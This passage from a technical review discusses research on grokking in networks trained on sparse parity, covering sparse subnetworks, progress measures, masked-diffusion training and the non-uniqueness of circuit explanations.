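Merrill and colleagues looked for the units that produce a network's predictions. They removed hidden units in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first. The active subnetwork is the smallest group of units left by this process that still gives the same answer as the full network on every string in a chosen set. Its size fell by orders of magnitude when the network began to generalise. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units out of 1,000.

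The researchers then traced those few units back through training. These units had weights similar in size to the others' until shortly before test accuracy jumped, when their weights grew rapidly. After the jump, the small group alone reproduced the full network's predictions on the test set, while the remaining units alone matched those predictions less and less. Merrill and colleagues interpret this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that generalises.

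Paren describes this work as corroborating the results of Barak and colleagues, though the timing seems to differ. Barak and colleagues saw gradual movement throughout the plateau, whereas Merrill and colleagues saw the units separate only near the end. The choice of measure could explain this. Merrill and colleagues measured the overall size of a unit's weights, which can hide early growth in the three weights that matter. If a unit has 40 equal weights and those three grow by half, the overall size rises by less than 5%.

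The sparse subnetwork may be a small lookup table. Three bits have eight combinations, and eight units can store one each while ignoring the other 37 bits. Merrill and colleagues also construct a six-unit version in which four units each detect one combination and two units cover the other four. Because the unit counts match, they suspect their networks learned something like these designs. A counting solution needs only four units, but none of the five runs produced one.

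This is a guess based on size. Removing the surviving units one at a time would test it, since removing a unit that stores one combination should change the output only for that combination. If the guess is right, the network has learned which three bits matter but still looks up their parity, as Paren's networks may have done with eight relevant bits.

The dense subnetwork may not be purely memorising either. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on addition and found that, before grokking, they solved about as many new problems as swapping the two numbers in a training problem would allow, such as 5 + 3 after training on 3 + 5. On division, where swapping doesn't help, accuracy on new problems before grokking was near zero. This evidence comes from a different task and kind of network, so the dense subnetwork could still be storing whole strings on parity.

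### Tests of these explanations since 2025

The newest work supports the idea that networks make gradual hidden progress on sparse parity, but casts doubt on any single measure of that progress. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs and transformers on several tasks, including the parity of three bits out of 40. They examined the activity in the final hidden layer separately from the output weights that turn it into an answer. To measure the quality of that activity, they projected it at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded the smallest number that still let a flat boundary separate the answers at least half the time.

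This number fell gradually throughout training. Across the tasks, between 5% and 50% of its total fall on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, the updates to the output weights were biased towards the training examples. This bias was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok. On this account, grokking happens because the output weights adapt to the training set before the hidden units are good enough to support the rule.

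Chou and colleagues also found that MLPs and transformers separated the answers through opposite changes in the geometry of their hidden activity. Networks with similar accuracy curves can therefore change differently inside, although geometry alone does not identify the procedure a network uses. They traced one well-known case of grokking, on handwritten digits, to the unusual training conditions of oversized initial weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Under standard training, generalisation was no longer delayed.

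*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tried earlier progress measures on a different parity task, in which a network must decide whether two integers are both even or both odd. The measures gave little warning of the fall in test loss. Weight movement levelled off early in training, and a measure of feature growth changed only when test loss did. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 passes through the data before test loss. A measure that works on sparse parity may therefore fail even on a closely related task.

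Another approach is to intervene during training. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) added seven mechanisms to an MLP and tested them on sparse parity and a noisy XOR task. The most helpful one made overactive units harder to activate and underactive units easier. The next most helpful kept only the largest connections. This second result fits the idea that sparse connections aid generalisation, but it does not show that ordinary networks generalise because they become sparse.

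Weight decay is another plausible cause, since it shrinks the units the network no longer needs. Yet Leon's review cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which grokking occurred without weight decay, and concludes that no unified explanation exists. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses the competition in a much simpler model, with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones that can fit the training data. The useful feature's coefficient is the product of two learned numbers, which makes its learning nonlinear. The timing is easier to study in this model, but the model receives the useful feature ready-made, while a parity network has to learn which bits to combine.

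### Hiding bits during training

Changing the training task can remove the delay before a network generalises. Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small transformer on the parity of six bits out of 20. With the usual training, it soon reached 100% accuracy on the training set but stayed at 50% on new strings for a long time before it generalised. They then used masked diffusion, a method for training language models that hides random parts of the input and trains the model to restore them. With this method, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

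Each masked example is a sequence of 21 symbols, the 20 bits followed by the answer. Huang and Mirzasoleiman draw a masking rate t at random for each example and hide each symbol with probability t. If exactly one of the seven linked symbols (the six relevant bits and the answer) is hidden, the other six determine it. In every other case, the visible symbols give no information about the hidden ones, and the best response is to favour neither value. They argue that training on these uninformative examples discourages memorisation because it penalises confident outputs.

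For k relevant bits, the share of informative examples is the average of (k + 1) × t × (1 − t)^k. With six relevant bits, it depends on the range of t as follows:

| Range of masking rates | Informative examples | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 23% | slower and unstable |
| 0 to 0.2 | 31% | among the fastest |
| 0 to 0.3 | 31% | among the fastest |
| 0 to 0.4 | 28% | slower and unstable |

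The two best ranges have the highest shares, as the theory predicts. But 28% is only slightly below 31%, so a lack of informative examples probably doesn't fully explain the trouble in the last row. Huang and Mirzasoleiman also blame excessive regularisation.

Masking removed the separate memorising phase in these runs, but it is not yet clear why. All runs used the same weight decay, so that does not explain the difference. Masking also turns each string into many different puzzles. With rates between 0 and 0.2, only about 1% of the training examples hide just the answer, as the test does. The network therefore has much less opportunity to memorise answers to complete strings, and it is also trained to infer each relevant bit from the others. Masking the inputs without penalising confident outputs on uninformative examples would help to separate these effects.

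The accuracy curves don't reveal whether the network calculates the parity of the six relevant bits or looks it up among their 64 combinations.

### Several explanations for one network

A successful intervention can support an explanation without ruling out others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network on two-bit XOR that was small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could assign logic gates to a subnetwork's units in 536 ways that were consistent with the units' activity.

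They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures for XOR and looking for places in the network that passed every interchange test. They found 159 such matches, with at least one for each procedure. An interchange test can therefore rule out a procedure, as in the three-bit example, but passing it does not make the procedure the only valid description.

Part of the ambiguity comes from the small size of the task. Two-bit parity has only four possible inputs, so many descriptions of a unit fit everything it does. The rule and the lookup table are also hard to tell apart at this size, because "either 10 or 01" is both a short logical formula for XOR and a complete list of the inputs whose answer is 1. Longer inputs would rule out more descriptions, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid explanations when one network had to compute several logic gates at once.

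However, the problem was worse in larger networks. Across networks trained on single logic gates, the median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subnetworks. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

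With parity, unlike with large models, researchers also know which bits matter, so they know which weights to watch and can check a proposed circuit against every combination of those bits. Merrill and colleagues speculate that selective weight growth might also explain sudden new abilities in language models. Their evidence is indirect. Weights grow steadily during the training of one language model, and a small set of large weights accounts for much of the behaviour of others.

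Huang and Mirzasoleiman tested whether their parity finding also held for an eight-billion-parameter language model. Concentrating training on informative masking rates, which they put at 0.45 to 0.55 for text, improved results on several multiple-choice tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, the model scored 73.8% when trained with this range, 76.8% with the full range from 0 to 1, and 78.5% with rates from 0.5 to 1. They suggest that a model learns to solve problems from scratch only when training hides nearly everything, a condition the parity analysis had treated as uninformative.
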